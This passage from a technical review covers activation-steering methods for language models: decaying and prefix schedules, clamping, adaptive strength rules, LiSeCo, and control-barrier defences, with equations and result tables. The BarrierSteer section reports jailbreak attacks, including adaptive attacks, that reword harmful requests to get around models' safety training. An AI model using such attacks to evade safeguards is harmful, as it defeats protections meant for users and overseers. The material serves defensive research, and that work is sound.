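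Zhu and Zhu also derive how strong one push must be to replace many. Compare pushes of strength λ at a set of positions S with a single push of strength β at one of those positions, j. Position i has attention weight aᵢ. The matching strength is:

β* = λ · (Σ aᵢ over all i in S) / aⱼ

A push changes the value at its position in proportion to its strength, and attention multiplies that change by the position's weight. The formula gives the strength at which one push produces the same total change as pushes at every steered position. If 128 positions receive equal attention, one push of 12.8 matches 128 pushes of 0.1. If attention is unequal, the required strength depends on which position is pushed. For example, if two steered positions receive a quarter and three quarters of the attention, matching a push of λ at both takes a single push of 4λ at the first or 1.33λ at the second.

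The match is only approximate because a push also changes the key at its position, and therefore the attention weights. The bound on the error contains the factor |q·W_K r|/√d. Here r is the steering vector, W_K is the matrix that produces keys, q is the query of the token that attends to the steered positions, and d is the number of entries in a key. If the push leaves the attention scores unchanged, this factor is zero and the match is exact. Zhu and Zhu compared 128 pushes of 0.1 with single pushes of various strengths on 100 harmful requests, and the predicted strength β* gave the smallest average difference in attention output.

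The proof assumes fixed states, with the same query and the same context in both cases before any push. It covers one head in one layer, without normalization or positional encoding. During generation, 128 pushes change which words the model writes, and therefore all later queries and keys. Attention also shifts from token to token, so a β* calculated for one token is wrong for the next.

In a model that rescales activations before computing values, normalization could prevent one large push from matching many small ones. Suppose each push is at right angles to the original activation and is measured in multiples of that activation's length. A push of 0.1 then gives a position a steered share of 0.0995, so 128 such positions with equal attention contribute 12.7 units in total. A single push of 12.8 gives its position a share of 0.997, about 8 percent of that total. A larger push can't make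 up the difference, because the share never exceeds 1.

Even a perfect match would not identify the best strength for controlling behavior, because a single push that reproduced the attention output of constant steering could also reproduce the damage it causes. A prefix is meant to keep the control without the damage. Zhu and Zhu therefore chose strengths by measured behavior and capability, not by β*.

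### Decaying strength on reasoning tasks

Xie used the power-law schedule to make two base models, the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, solve math problems step by step. The steering vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction, and Xie steered along the direction of a single feature associated with reasoning. The starting strength was 600 for the smaller model and 400 for the larger one, and it fell to about 1 within eight or nine tokens.

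In the smaller model, steering at a constant strength of 600 produced "Since Since Since" and nothing useful. A constant strength of 200 preserved some accuracy but was not the best choice. The decaying schedule started the answer with a suitable word and then left the model to continue. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, counting an answer as correct if the right number appears anywhere in the output.

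| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8% | 22.4% |
| Decaying steering | 18.9% | 52.2% |
| One word added to the prompt, no steering | 18.4% ("Since") | 51.6% ("to") |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.3% | 69.7% |

Adding one word to the prompt worked about as well as steering. Across four sets of math problems and both models, the two methods never differed by more than 2.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that early steering affects the rest of the answer through the text it produces. Steering apparently did little more than select the opening word, and more steering in the same direction could only select that word again.

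Xie also compared decay exponents, including 1 and 2, at a starting strength of 400. Accuracy was highest with an exponent of 3 on GSM8K and 4 on another dataset. A larger exponent makes the strength fall faster, but it also reduces the total steering. Over 100 tokens, the total is 8.4 times the starting strength for an exponent of 1, 2.5 times for 2, 1.6 times for 3 and 1.3 times for 4. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether accuracy improved because the steering was concentrated early or because there was less of it.

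### Vectors trained for the prompt

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained steering vectors for use on the prompt. They optimized the vector and its strength together so that the steered model would reproduce example answers containing a given concept, rather than computing the vector by averaging activations. Their preferred version applies the vector only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. They compared it with vectors trained in the same way but applied to every token of the prompt and the answer.

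The steering score below runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well an answer expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The math problems are a condensed version of GSM8K, with prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering score, every token | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Steering score, four prompt tokens | 0.76 | 0.86 | 1.05 |
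| Math accuracy, no steering | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Math accuracy, every token | 10.7% | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Math accuracy, four prompt tokens | 50.5% | 68.4% | 78.2% |
| Steering score on math, every token | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Steering score on math, four prompt tokens | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1.04 |

Steering every token left the models almost unable to do arithmetic. Steering only four prompt tokens did much less harm, but on these long prompts it also produced lower steering scores in the two Gemma models, so weaker steering may account for some of their higher accuracy. In the Qwen model, steering only the prompt tokens produced both higher accuracy and a higher steering score than steering every token.

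In the blog post *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner*, Bao (2026) asked a model about a book while steering it toward video and multimedia. When every token was steered, the model described videos as part of the book. With prompt-only steering, it described the book as a source of ideas for videos, which makes more sense. Bao also notes that the four tokens steered in the prompt-only case mostly belong to the fixed template around each user message. They contain none of the question's content, so overwriting them may do little harm.

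The best evidence on compounding comes from a side experiment in which Bao and colleagues steered the entire prompt (13 to 21 tokens on average) but no generated tokens. At the best settings, steering the whole prompt scored lower overall than steering every token (0.54, 0.71 and 0.88 for the three models, against 0.65, 0.86 and 0.93), although it could express the concept more strongly. Quality can therefore suffer badly even when no generated token is steered.

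The vectors in these comparisons differ because each was trained for the positions where it would be used. Bao and colleagues found that the best directions differ across positions, and warn that vectors trained for every token can't simply be moved to the prompt. Zhu and Zhu's results suggest that ordinary mean-difference vectors can still work on a single prompt token if the strength is retuned.

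### Fewer pushes or less compounding?

Steering over shorter spans often preserves more capability. This could happen because the total dose is smaller, even if repeated pushes don't amplify one another. For example, if every steered token had the same 0.1 percent chance of starting a loop, 39 percent of texts with 500 steered tokens would contain a loop, compared with 0.5 percent of texts with 5.

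The same objection applies to the decaying schedules. In Xie's schedule, with a starting strength of 600 and an exponent of 3, the pushes total about 970. Constant steering at 200 exceeds that total at the fifth token. Scalena and colleagues found that linear decay gave lower perplexity than constant steering at the same starting strength, but its total is half as large. A fairer comparison would start the decay at 2 and hold the constant strength at 1. One-time cache edits and the early-token steering that reduced collapse in the ICML workshop study also involve fewer edits than constant steering.

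Bao and colleagues varied the dose by reducing the strength of their every-token vectors to 80 and 50 percent. The weaker vectors still gave a worse balance between benchmark accuracy and resistance to prompts that told the model to avoid the concept than prompt-only vectors did. This weakens the dose explanation a little. But even at half strength, the every-token vectors edit several hundred tokens in an answer of that length, while the prompt-only vectors edit four.

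Equal total strength would not make the comparison fair either. Five pushes of strength 1 and 500 pushes of strength 0.01 both add up to 5, but in the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, a weak push raises cross-entropy in proportion to the square of its strength. By that measure, the five pushes do 100 times as much direct damage as the 500. For very strong pushes, the total instead overstates the effect, because normalization limits it.

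A dose-matched test should therefore keep the vector, the strength and the number of pushes the same and change only their spacing. For example, researchers could give each text 50 pushes within 500 tokens, either at 50 consecutive tokens or at every tenth token. Eshraghi and colleagues already compare methods at equal strength and an equal expected share of steered tokens, but their methods also differ in the kind of token they select, whereas this test would steer at positions that follow a fixed pattern.

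One word in the opening can decide the whole answer, so both groups could start from the same unsteered opening of 50 tokens. The block of consecutive pushes would then begin at a random point after it. All texts should be the same length, and an unsteered group would show how often the model loops anyway.

The first-order model predicts these peak shifts in the alignment reading, with g = 0.2:

| Persistence φ | 50 consecutive pushes | 50 pushes, one every ten tokens |
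|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

If consecutive pushes cause more collapses than spaced ones, the effects of the pushes add up but fade during the gaps. Equal rates of collapse could mean either that the effects don't carry over from one push to the next or that they don't fade. Where the loops start would distinguish the two cases, because the fortieth push is more likely than the tenth to start a loop only if effects accumulate.

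Researchers can run a similar control for decay schedules by applying the same strengths in reverse order, from weak to strong. This leaves the total and the sum of squares unchanged. If the decaying version gives better text with as much of the target behavior, the benefit comes from the timing of the steering, not the amount. That still wouldn't prove compounding, since early steering might be more effective just because it determines the opening words.

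## Setting the strength from the current activation

A steering strength that suits one prompt can be too weak or too strong for another, and a schedule cannot correct for this difference. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct toward the Eiffel Tower. When asked "Who are you?", the model answered as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and wrote repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it gave an ordinary answer at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

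Other rules measure the model's state at each token and compute the strength from that measurement. They work in closed loop but have no memory, so two tokens with the same measurement always get the same strength. The basin method of Finlayson and colleagues is one such rule. Eshraghi and colleagues tested another alongside their main controller, which also uses earlier readings. This rule applies a fixed-size push only to the tokens with the lowest alignment readings.

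### Adding a vector or clamping its reading

Clamping moves the alignment reading v·h to a fixed target c. With v of length 1, the formula is:

h ← h + (c − v·h)v

Suppose two tokens have readings of 1 and 4 and the target is 5. Clamping adds 4 to the first reading and 1 to the second, so both end at 5. Constant steering with the same average push adds 2.5 to each, which leaves them at 3.5 and 6.5. The target c is the setpoint in control terms, and setting c = 0 removes the direction. The formula doesn't cap the push, so with a target of 5, a reading of −20 would get a push of 25.

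*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, includes a variant called a minimum clamp, which changes only readings below the target. Another variant, in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), multiplies selected entries of the activation by 1 + γ. The table applies each rule to a single reading.

| Rule | Reading of 1 becomes | Reading of 4 becomes | Reading of 7 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
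| Add 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Clamp to 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Clamp to 5 only if below 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 10.5 |

Multiplying the reading makes the steering strength depend on the current activation. But the push is largest when the reading is already highest, so a rule can adapt to the activation without correcting any error.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) clamps the reading after steering to a range, an idea it credits to Louapre, and restores the activation's original length. It found a consistent benefit from these safeguards but tested them only together, so the clamp's separate effect is unknown.

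### The Eiffel Tower experiments

Louapre wanted to reproduce Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic clamped a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet so that the model kept referring to the Golden Gate Bridge. The steering vector came from a sparse autoencoder for layer 15 of the Llama model. The autoencoder's Eiffel Tower feature had a maximum natural activation of 4.77.

Louapre first added the vector at a range of constant strengths, using 50 prompts and answers of up to 256 tokens. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for mentioning the tower, for following the instruction and for fluency.

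| Strength | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|
| Below 5 | Almost the same as without steering |
| 5 to 10 | More mentions of the tower, less fluency, with an abrupt change around 7 to 9 |
| Above 10 | Fewer mentions, and strings such as "E E E E E" |

Activations at layer 15 have a typical length of about 15, so the useful range lies near half that length. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, a push of that size gives a steered share of about 0.45, close to the 0.5 at which task scores peaked in Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments. Anthropic reported using 5 to 10 times a feature's highest natural activation, which would be roughly 25 to 50 here, but in Llama, strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish.

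The best strength was 8.5. On 400 prompts with answers of up to 512 tokens, the model steered at that strength scored 1.03 for mentioning the tower and 1.35 for following the instruction, but only 0.78 for fluency. An unsteered model told to mention the tower scored 1.55 for fluency. In the steered answers, 27 percent of the three-word sequences were repeats.

Louapre then clamped the feature at 8.5 instead of adding 8.5. The model mentioned the tower more, and the other scores did not get worse. Fluency did not clearly improve until Louapre also lowered the sampling temperature and penalized tokens that had already appeared. Both changes act on the choice of the next token rather than on the activations. Steering eight features in four layers at once brought only marginal further gains.

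Louapre tried clamping partly because of a form of compounding. Once the text is about the Eiffel Tower, the feature's activation may already be high, and constant steering adds the full push on top. Clamping prevents this excess, so it should have noticeably reduced the repetition if the excess was the cause. The lack of a noticeable reduction is only weak evidence against compounding. The feature was active on just 0.007 percent of tokens in the reference data, so at most tokens the two methods may have added nearly the same amount.

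The increase in mentions is harder to explain. Clamping to 8.5 adds more than 8.5 only where the reading is negative. Louapre suggests that other features of the model may suppress the concept in response to steering, and clamping would compensate where this suppression lowers the reading.

*AxBench* found the opposite for features of two Gemma 2 models, where clamping was worse than adding on average, though it improved markedly from the 2-billion-parameter model to the 9-billion one. The minimum clamp made no significant difference, which suggests that lowering high readings neither helped nor hurt much. *AxBench* also ranked steering with sparse autoencoders well below prompting, a ranking that *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes.

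*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares a fixed coefficient with two methods, StTP and StMP, that steer toward a target reading. At strengths of 4 or more, steering toward compassion with the fixed coefficient lengthened responses from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, while StTP and StMP kept them at or below the normal length. Steering toward honesty did not change the length with any of the three methods. Using a target may prevent overlong output for some behaviors, but these results do not separate the effect of feedback from the effect of a smaller total push.

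### Two rules from 2024

Scalena and colleagues designed Dynamic Activation Composition so that users would not have to tune the strength for each behavior. At every step, the model predicts the next token without steering and again with a test push of strength 2. The method takes the most probable tokens from each prediction, up to a set total probability, and merges the two lists. It then rescales both predictions so that each adds up to 1 over the merged list. The strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how much two distributions differ, with a cap of 2:

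αₜ = min(Σ p(z)·ln(p(z)/q(z)), 2)

Here p(z) is the probability of token z without steering and q(z) its probability with the test push. Suppose the merged list contains only "The" and its Italian equivalent "Il". If the test push lowers "The" from 90 to 10 percent and raises "Il" from 10 to 90 percent, the strength is 1.76. After a few Italian words, the unsteered model might already give "Il" 90 percent, and the test push might raise this to 95 percent, which gives a strength of 0.02.

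The divergence measures how much a push would change the next word. It is not a control error, because the method has no setpoint. A small divergence can mean that the text already shows the behavior or that the vector has no effect at that token. A longer steering vector needs a smaller strength, but it usually produces a larger divergence, so the rule raises the strength.

Scalena and colleagues tested the method only on their Mistral model, steering it toward another language and, at the same time, toward unsafe or informal answers. In most cases the method gave the best balance between control and perplexity. The average steering strength fell sharply after the first few tokens. For unsafe answers, it dropped as soon as the model began to comply with the request.

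The gain in fluency varied between behaviors. In one example of steering toward formal style, constant steering at strength 1 raised perplexity by 36.8 compared with a text written after worked examples, while the adaptive strength raised it by 21.9. In an Italian example, both raised it by 1.1.

Adaptive Activation Steering measures the state with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads. Each probe estimates the probability p(a) that an activation a belongs to a truthful answer. The strength is:

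α(1 − p(a) + β)

Here α and β are constants, so the strength never exceeds α(1 + β). With α = 12 and β = 0, an activation with a truthfulness score of 0.2 gets a push of strength 9.6, and one with a score of 0.9 gets 1.2.

The method also sorts questions into clusters and gives each cluster its own probes and steering directions. Wang and colleagues tested the clustering and the activation-based strength separately on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit false answers. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on a score that combines truthfulness with informativeness. Without steering, the model scored 23.1.

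| | Constant strength | Adaptive strength |
|---|---|---|
| One set of directions | 27.6 | 29.7 |
| Several sets of directions | 40.4 | 42.3 |

Adaptive strength added about 2 points in both cases, while the additional directions added almost 13. Wang and colleagues left the effect on the smoothness of generated text to future work, so their results provide evidence of a small gain in control but no evidence about collapse.

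These two adaptive rules did not consistently beat short prefixes in Zhu and Zhu's 2026 experiments, but the comparison may understate their performance. Zhu and Zhu tested the strength rule of Wang and colleagues with a single mean-difference vector, without the several sets of directions that had produced most of the original gain. They also kept the original constants, although they steered the residual stream and the 2024 methods steered attention heads in other models. Dynamic Activation Composition has the further drawback of needing extra forward passes for every token.

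### In-Distribution Steering

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, October 2025) proposes using the strongest push that keeps the activation typical of prompts with the target behavior. The method collects activations at the last token of such prompts and reduces them to the few dimensions along which they vary most. It then measures the Mahalanobis distance D from an activation to the average of these examples. This distance works like a number of standard deviations, so a shift of a given size counts for more in a direction where the examples vary little.

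The limit ε is the 95th percentile of the examples' own distances. The strength is:

α = the largest value for which D(h + αv) ≤ ε

Squaring both sides turns the condition into aα² + bα + c ≤ 0, where a, b and c depend on the activation, the vector and the examples. The largest α that satisfies it is (−b + √(b² − 4ac))/2a. If b² − 4ac is negative, moving the activation along v cannot bring it into the typical region, and the method uses α = −b/2a, which brings it as close as possible.

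Suppose the examples have an average reading of 5 along v with a standard deviation of 1, and ε is 2. An activation that is average in every other direction can go up to a reading of 7, so the strength is 6 for a reading of 1 and 3 for a reading of 4. If an activation is also 1.2 standard deviations from the average in an unrelated direction, only √(2² − 1.2²) = 1.6 remains along v, and the limit falls to 6.6. The formula gives a negative strength for a reading above the limit.

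The method thus resembles clamping, with a target that depends on the rest of the activation. It moves even typical activations out to the edge of the region, unlike methods that correct only activations outside a permitted region. It steers at every layer where the vector adequately separates examples with the behavior from examples without it.

Vogels and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on open-ended generation for three behaviors. Averaged over the behaviors, In-Distribution Steering corrected 43 to 64 percent of the answers that lacked the target behavior, depending on the model, while constant steering at strength 1 corrected 26 to 41 percent. Perplexity was slightly higher with In-Distribution Steering in all six models.

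For Gemma 2 2B, Vogels and colleagues also report the average strength over layers and tokens:

| Behavior | Method | Average strength | Answers corrected | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Constant | 0.08 | 27% | 5.5 |
| Hallucination | In-Distribution | 0.21 | 33% | 6.1 |
| Short-sighted choices | Constant | 0.08 | 2% | 4.3 |
| Short-sighted choices | In-Distribution | 0.33 | 22% | 4.0 |
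| Refusal | Constant | 0.08 | 93% | 6.9 |
| Refusal | In-Distribution | 0.12 | 92% | 7.9 |

The adaptive method steered more in all three cases, and its advantage was largest where it steered most. The extra steering may explain part of the gain, but probably not all of it. When Vogels and colleagues raised the constant strength to 1.5, average control improved in three models and declined in the other three. Layer choice could also contribute, because In-Distribution Steering selects its own layers.

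The same experiments include an adaptive rule that caused collapse. The method, called MERA, raises a reading to a threshold λ if it is below it and otherwise does nothing:

α = max(0, (λ − v·h)/‖v‖²)

Vogels and colleagues set λ using text messages labeled as spam or not spam. On the refusal task with Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity was 27.5 for MERA and 5.4 for In-Distribution Steering. In one answer, Gemma 2 2B wrote "Here are some common", followed by fragments and repetitions of "Here". A controller with an unsuitable setpoint can damage text much as an excessive constant strength does, because it keeps steering strongly while the error remains.

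Vogels and colleagues argue that the collapse happens because repeated strong pushes accumulate and drive the activations away from typical values. In support, they note that strong steering is generally acceptable when the model has to produce only one token. In Gemma 2 2B, MERA corrected all the wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about refusal but only 1 percent in open-ended generation. This fits their explanation, but a single-letter answer would also hide damage present from the first token. In their plots, MERA's strength stays high through successive layers, so the damage could also arise within each forward pass.

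### Dynamically scaled steering

A method from December 2025 separates the question of when to steer from the question of how. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a classifier at each layer to distinguish unwanted text, such as toxic sentences, from neutral text. For every token, the classifier computes a number g between 0 and 1:

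g = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ·h + b)))

Training sets θ and b. The method then mixes the original activation with its steered version T(h):

h ← (1 − g)h + g·T(h)

If the steering adds λv, the formula reduces to h + gλv, so the strength is at most λ. With λ = 2, a token with g = 0.9 is steered with strength 1.8, and one with g = 0.05 with strength 0.1. If the classifier cannot separate the two kinds of text, g stays near 0.5 and the method becomes constant steering with a strength of about λ/2.

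Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues needed only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences for the classifier, and averaged the activations over each sentence because they had no labels for individual tokens. They varied λ from 0 to 10, with and without the classifier. The table gives the lowest toxicity each method reached while raising perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5 percent and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3 percent.

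| Toxicity of completions | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| MERA | 13.2% | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| Constant steering | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Constant steering scaled by g | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

This comparison is fairer than one with an arbitrary constant, because constant steering could also use its best strength. But both measures of damage use neutral text, where g should be close to 0. They show that the method barely changes such text, which allows a larger λ for toxic text, but they do not measure how well the steered completions read.

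The printed examples suggest that those completions can still break down. In one test, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas. For a story about an old man in a forest, which needed no steering, constant steering produced a remark about programming, while steering scaled by the classifier, at twice the strength, let the story continue. But for a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, which did need steering, the scaled version produced a claim that the monkey "lives in the file", followed by more nonsense.

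### Are the gains evidence of compounding?

Most of these gains can arise without compounding. Louapre's two questions and the story about the old man show that some prompts need a strong push and others a weak one or none. A constant strength for all prompts will be wrong for many from the first token. An adaptive rule can avoid this error even if each push has no effect on later ones.

The falling steering strengths in Dynamic Activation Composition are better evidence that effects carry over from token to token. They support the text route, but they show only that later steering is often unnecessary. They don't show whether it also does increasing damage.

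The first-order model of Eshraghi and colleagues indicates what to look for. Let d be the shift in the alignment reading from its unsteered level, r the desired shift, and r − d the size of the push at each token. With persistence φ and an effect g of each unit of push (not the classifier output above), the equation becomes:

d(t+1) = φd(t) + g(r − d(t)) = (φ − g)d(t) + gr

Feedback reduces the effective persistence from φ to φ − g. With g = 0.2 and φ = 1.01, the shift grows without limit under constant steering but settles at 1.05r under the adaptive rule. With φ = 0.9, the adaptive rule settles at 0.67r, short of its target, with a remaining push of 0.33r. A constant push of 0.33r eventually reaches the same level. In the linear model, a memoryless rule therefore has a lasting advantage over a well-chosen constant strength only if φ is at least 1.

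Researchers could test this by recording the strengths that an adaptive rule uses on each prompt, then generating a second text from the same prompt with the strength fixed at their average. If both versions are equally fluent, the benefit came from giving each prompt a suitable amount of steering. If the constant version collapses more often, and the difference grows as the text gets longer, the rule must be preventing something that builds up during generation.

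## Keeping activations inside a permitted region

Some controllers use a permitted range for a measured feature, such as the toxicity that a probe detects in the current activation. They do nothing while the measurement is within this range, and otherwise make the smallest correction that meets a stated condition. Unlike constant steering, this should leave most ordinary text untouched.

### LiSeCo

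In LiSeCo, short for Linear Semantic Control, the measurement is a linear probe. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, train a probe w at each layer, so that an activation h has the reading w·h. They choose a lower limit L and an upper limit U, then look for the shortest correction θ that puts the reading inside this band:

minimize ‖θ‖² subject to L ≤ w·(h + θ) ≤ U

If the reading is already in the band, the shortest correction is zero. Suppose instead that it is above U. Any correction consists of a part along w and a part at right angles to w. The part at right angles adds length without changing the reading, so the shortest correction has only the part along w and can be written θ = kw. It brings the reading to w·h + k‖w‖², and it should stop at the edge of the band, where this equals U. Solving for k gives:

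θ = (U − w·h)w/‖w‖²

For a reading below L, the formula is the same with L in place of U.

Suppose the permitted band runs from 0 to 1 and the probe has length 1. A reading of 1.4 gets a correction of −0.4, which brings it to 1. A reading of −0.3 gets a correction of 0.3, and a reading of 0.7 gets none. If the band's lower limit L and upper limit U are equal, the method becomes clamping.

The actual probes convert the reading into a probability with a logistic function. A limit of p on the probability is then a limit of ln(p/(1−p)) on the reading, and the same formula applies. In their comparison with other methods, Cheng and Amo Alonso limited the probability of toxicity to 0.005, or a reading of −5.3. This limit is strict enough that an activation the probe rates as 90 percent likely to be non-toxic, with a reading of −2.2, still gets a correction.

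Making the smallest correction at each layer may not minimize the total correction, because a small push early on might avoid larger ones later. Cheng and Amo Alonso state the problem for all layers together but solve it one layer at a time, because only that version has a simple formula. Methods that use the layers' Jacobians, which describe how small changes pass through each layer, can account for later layers.

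### LiSeCo's effect on text

Cheng and Amo Alonso tested base versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B. They gave the models the first ten words of a text and steered the continuation to be less toxic, less negative or in Spanish. The corrected readings fell inside the band, as the formula requires, but the text matched the limits less closely. Stricter limits steadily lowered the share of toxic and negative continuations but brought neither to zero, and only the choice of language responded over the full range.

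Because LiSeCo does not change activations inside the band, it left toxicity and perplexity roughly unchanged for prompts that already led to harmless continuations, while prompting and activation addition made the text less natural. LiSeCo also reduced negativity more than either method.

These experiments are weak evidence about fluency collapse. The continuations had at most 100 tokens, the sampling method penalized repeated tokens, and the measure of naturalness was perplexity, which can be low for text that repeats itself. The activation-addition baseline steered only the first token position, so the comparison does not show whether LiSeCo would do better than constant steering.

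A test of different layers is more informative. The table gives the average probability, according to a separate classifier, that a continuation was in Spanish, along with the continuation's perplexity.

| Corrected layers | Llama: Spanish | Llama: perplexity | Mistral: Spanish | Mistral: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One middle layer | 0.78 | 9.0 | 0.57 | 8.6 |
| Layer 8 and above | 0.99 | 11.0 | 0.99 | 11.8 |
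| All layers | 0.99 | 21.5 | 0.98 | 41.8 |

Correcting a single layer was not enough, so an activation can be in the "Spanish" region at one layer and still lead to English text. Correcting every layer satisfied the most constraints, but it gave the highest perplexity and did not produce more Spanish text. In Gemma, though, correcting every layer did not raise perplexity.

### Control barrier functions

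LiSeCo checks each activation separately. A control barrier function also accounts for which way the state is moving. The function is a score b that is positive inside the permitted region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The closer the state is to the boundary, the more slowly b may fall.

Suppose b is a car's distance from a wall, and the driver may approach at no more than half that distance per second. At 10 meters the speed limit is 5 meters per second, and at 1 meter it is 0.5 meters per second. The car can get as close to the wall as the driver likes but never hits it.

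In symbols, the state h changes at the rate f(h) + g(h)u, where f is its motion without control, u is the input and g describes the input's effect. The score b is a control barrier function if, for every state, some input can satisfy:

∇b·(f(h) + g(h)u) ≥ −κb(h)

The left side is the rate at which b changes, and ∇b points in the direction in which b rises fastest. The constant κ is 0.5 in the car example. The general definition allows other increasing functions in place of κb. If the controller always satisfies the condition, b stays at or above b(0)e^(−κt), so a state that starts inside the region remains there. Outside the region, b is negative, and the same condition makes b rise toward zero.

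### BarrierSteer

BarrierSteer, introduced in *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, February 2026), applies this condition with a learned score. The method trains four small neural networks to separate the activations of safe and unsafe answers at layer 20. Unlike LiSeCo's linear probe, these networks can learn curved boundaries. The training data contain about 2.75 million activations per model. Every token of an unsafe answer counts as unsafe, even a word like "the".

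At each token, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It computes the four scores for the current activation hₜ. If none is negative, it changes nothing.
2. Otherwise, it merges them into one score b, a smooth approximation of the lowest.
3. It treats the change since the previous token, u₀ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁, as the current motion.
4. It finds the motion u closest to u₀ that satisfies ∇b·u ≥ −κb, and replaces hₜ with hₜ₋₁ + u.

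The correction has a closed form, for the same geometric reason as in LiSeCo:

hₜ ← hₜ + max(0, −κb − ∇b·u₀)·∇b/‖∇b‖²

Suppose the reading is one-dimensional and values up to 1 are permitted, so b is 1 minus the reading, and set κ = 0.1. If the reading has just risen from 1.2 to 1.4, a correction of −0.24 brings it to 1.16, which is still outside the region. If it has just fallen from 2 to 1.4, there is no correction because it is already falling fast enough. LiSeCo would move the reading to 1 in both cases.

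Of the 0.24 in this example, 0.2 cancels the latest rise and only 0.04 depends on κ. Even a very small κ can therefore produce large corrections. This may be why κ = 0.001 was enough to cut successful attacks on Qwen2 1.5B from 23.9 to 0.2 percent.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on 80 harmful requests that were not in the training data. They used nine attack methods to reword the requests to get around each model's safety training. The last two columns give results for an adaptive attack, which searches for prompts that work against the defended model.

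| Successful attacks | No defense | Constant steering | BarrierSteer | Adaptive, no defense | Adaptive, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% | 51.3% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 6.5% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% | 19.1% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

The paper's text gives κ = 0.01 for these results, but its full list of strengths shows that three of the models used 0.1 and only Qwen used 0.01. For Gemma, 64 to 73 percent of adaptive attacks succeeded at the six other strengths, so its 53 percent is not good evidence of protection. Constant steering is also a weak baseline here because its strength was fixed at 1.

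The barrier does more than detect unsafe activations. When Tran and colleagues used it only to decide when to add the constant vector, 18.2 percent of attacks on Gemma still succeeded. The curved boundary of the neural barriers also helped. In a test with 14 categories of harm, Qwen gave harmful answers to 22.8 percent of prompts without steering, 2.9 percent with linear barriers and 0.9 percent with neural barriers.

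The corrections add little computing time. Each takes 2.4 milliseconds, and generating a set of answers took 39.4 seconds with them and 35.3 seconds without. SaP, an earlier method that finds its corrections by gradient descent, took 102 seconds.

The cost to the model's abilities depends on the strength. On Ministral, doubling κ had a drastic effect:

| Ministral 8B | Accuracy on math problems | Harmless requests refused |
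|---|---|---|
| No steering | 64.2% | 20.4% |
| κ = 0.1 | 62.6% | 21.0% |
| κ = 0.2 | 10.3% | 68.3% |

This abrupt change resembles the thresholds for constant steering, although the controller solves the same barrier condition at both strengths. The scores do not show whether the model refused the math problems, reasoned badly or wrote incoherent text. Accuracy at κ = 0.2 also had a standard deviation of 14.5 percentage points across training runs.

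Qwen's math accuracy fell from 24.9 to 13.0 percent even at κ = 0.001. Constant steering and SaP produced almost the same drop, so the barrier may not be the cause. On Gemma, the quality score for ordinary conversations hardly changed, at 7.15 with BarrierSteer and 7.19 without it. This is good evidence that the method can preserve the quality of ordinary text, but the score does not measure the quality of answers to attacks. An incoherent answer to an attack would normally count as a successful defense because it is not harmful.

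### A barrier with a safety margin

A control barrier function allows the state to come arbitrarily close to the boundary, where a small error can push it across. A method from October 2026 adds a margin. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, define the clearance b as a toxicity threshold minus the toxicity score of the last token. To keep b above a margin ε, they use a barrier Lyapunov function, which grows without limit as b approaches ε:

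V(b) = ln(b/(b − ε))

With ε = 0.1, V is 0.41 at a clearance of 0.3, 0.69 at 0.2 and 2.4 at 0.11. The controller has to bring V down toward its value at a target clearance b_c:

dV/dt ≤ −β(V(b) − V(b_c))

With β = 2 and a target of 0.3, a clearance of 0.2 must rise at a rate of at least 0.115 per unit of time. An ordinary barrier with κ = 1 would let it fall at a rate of up to 0.2.

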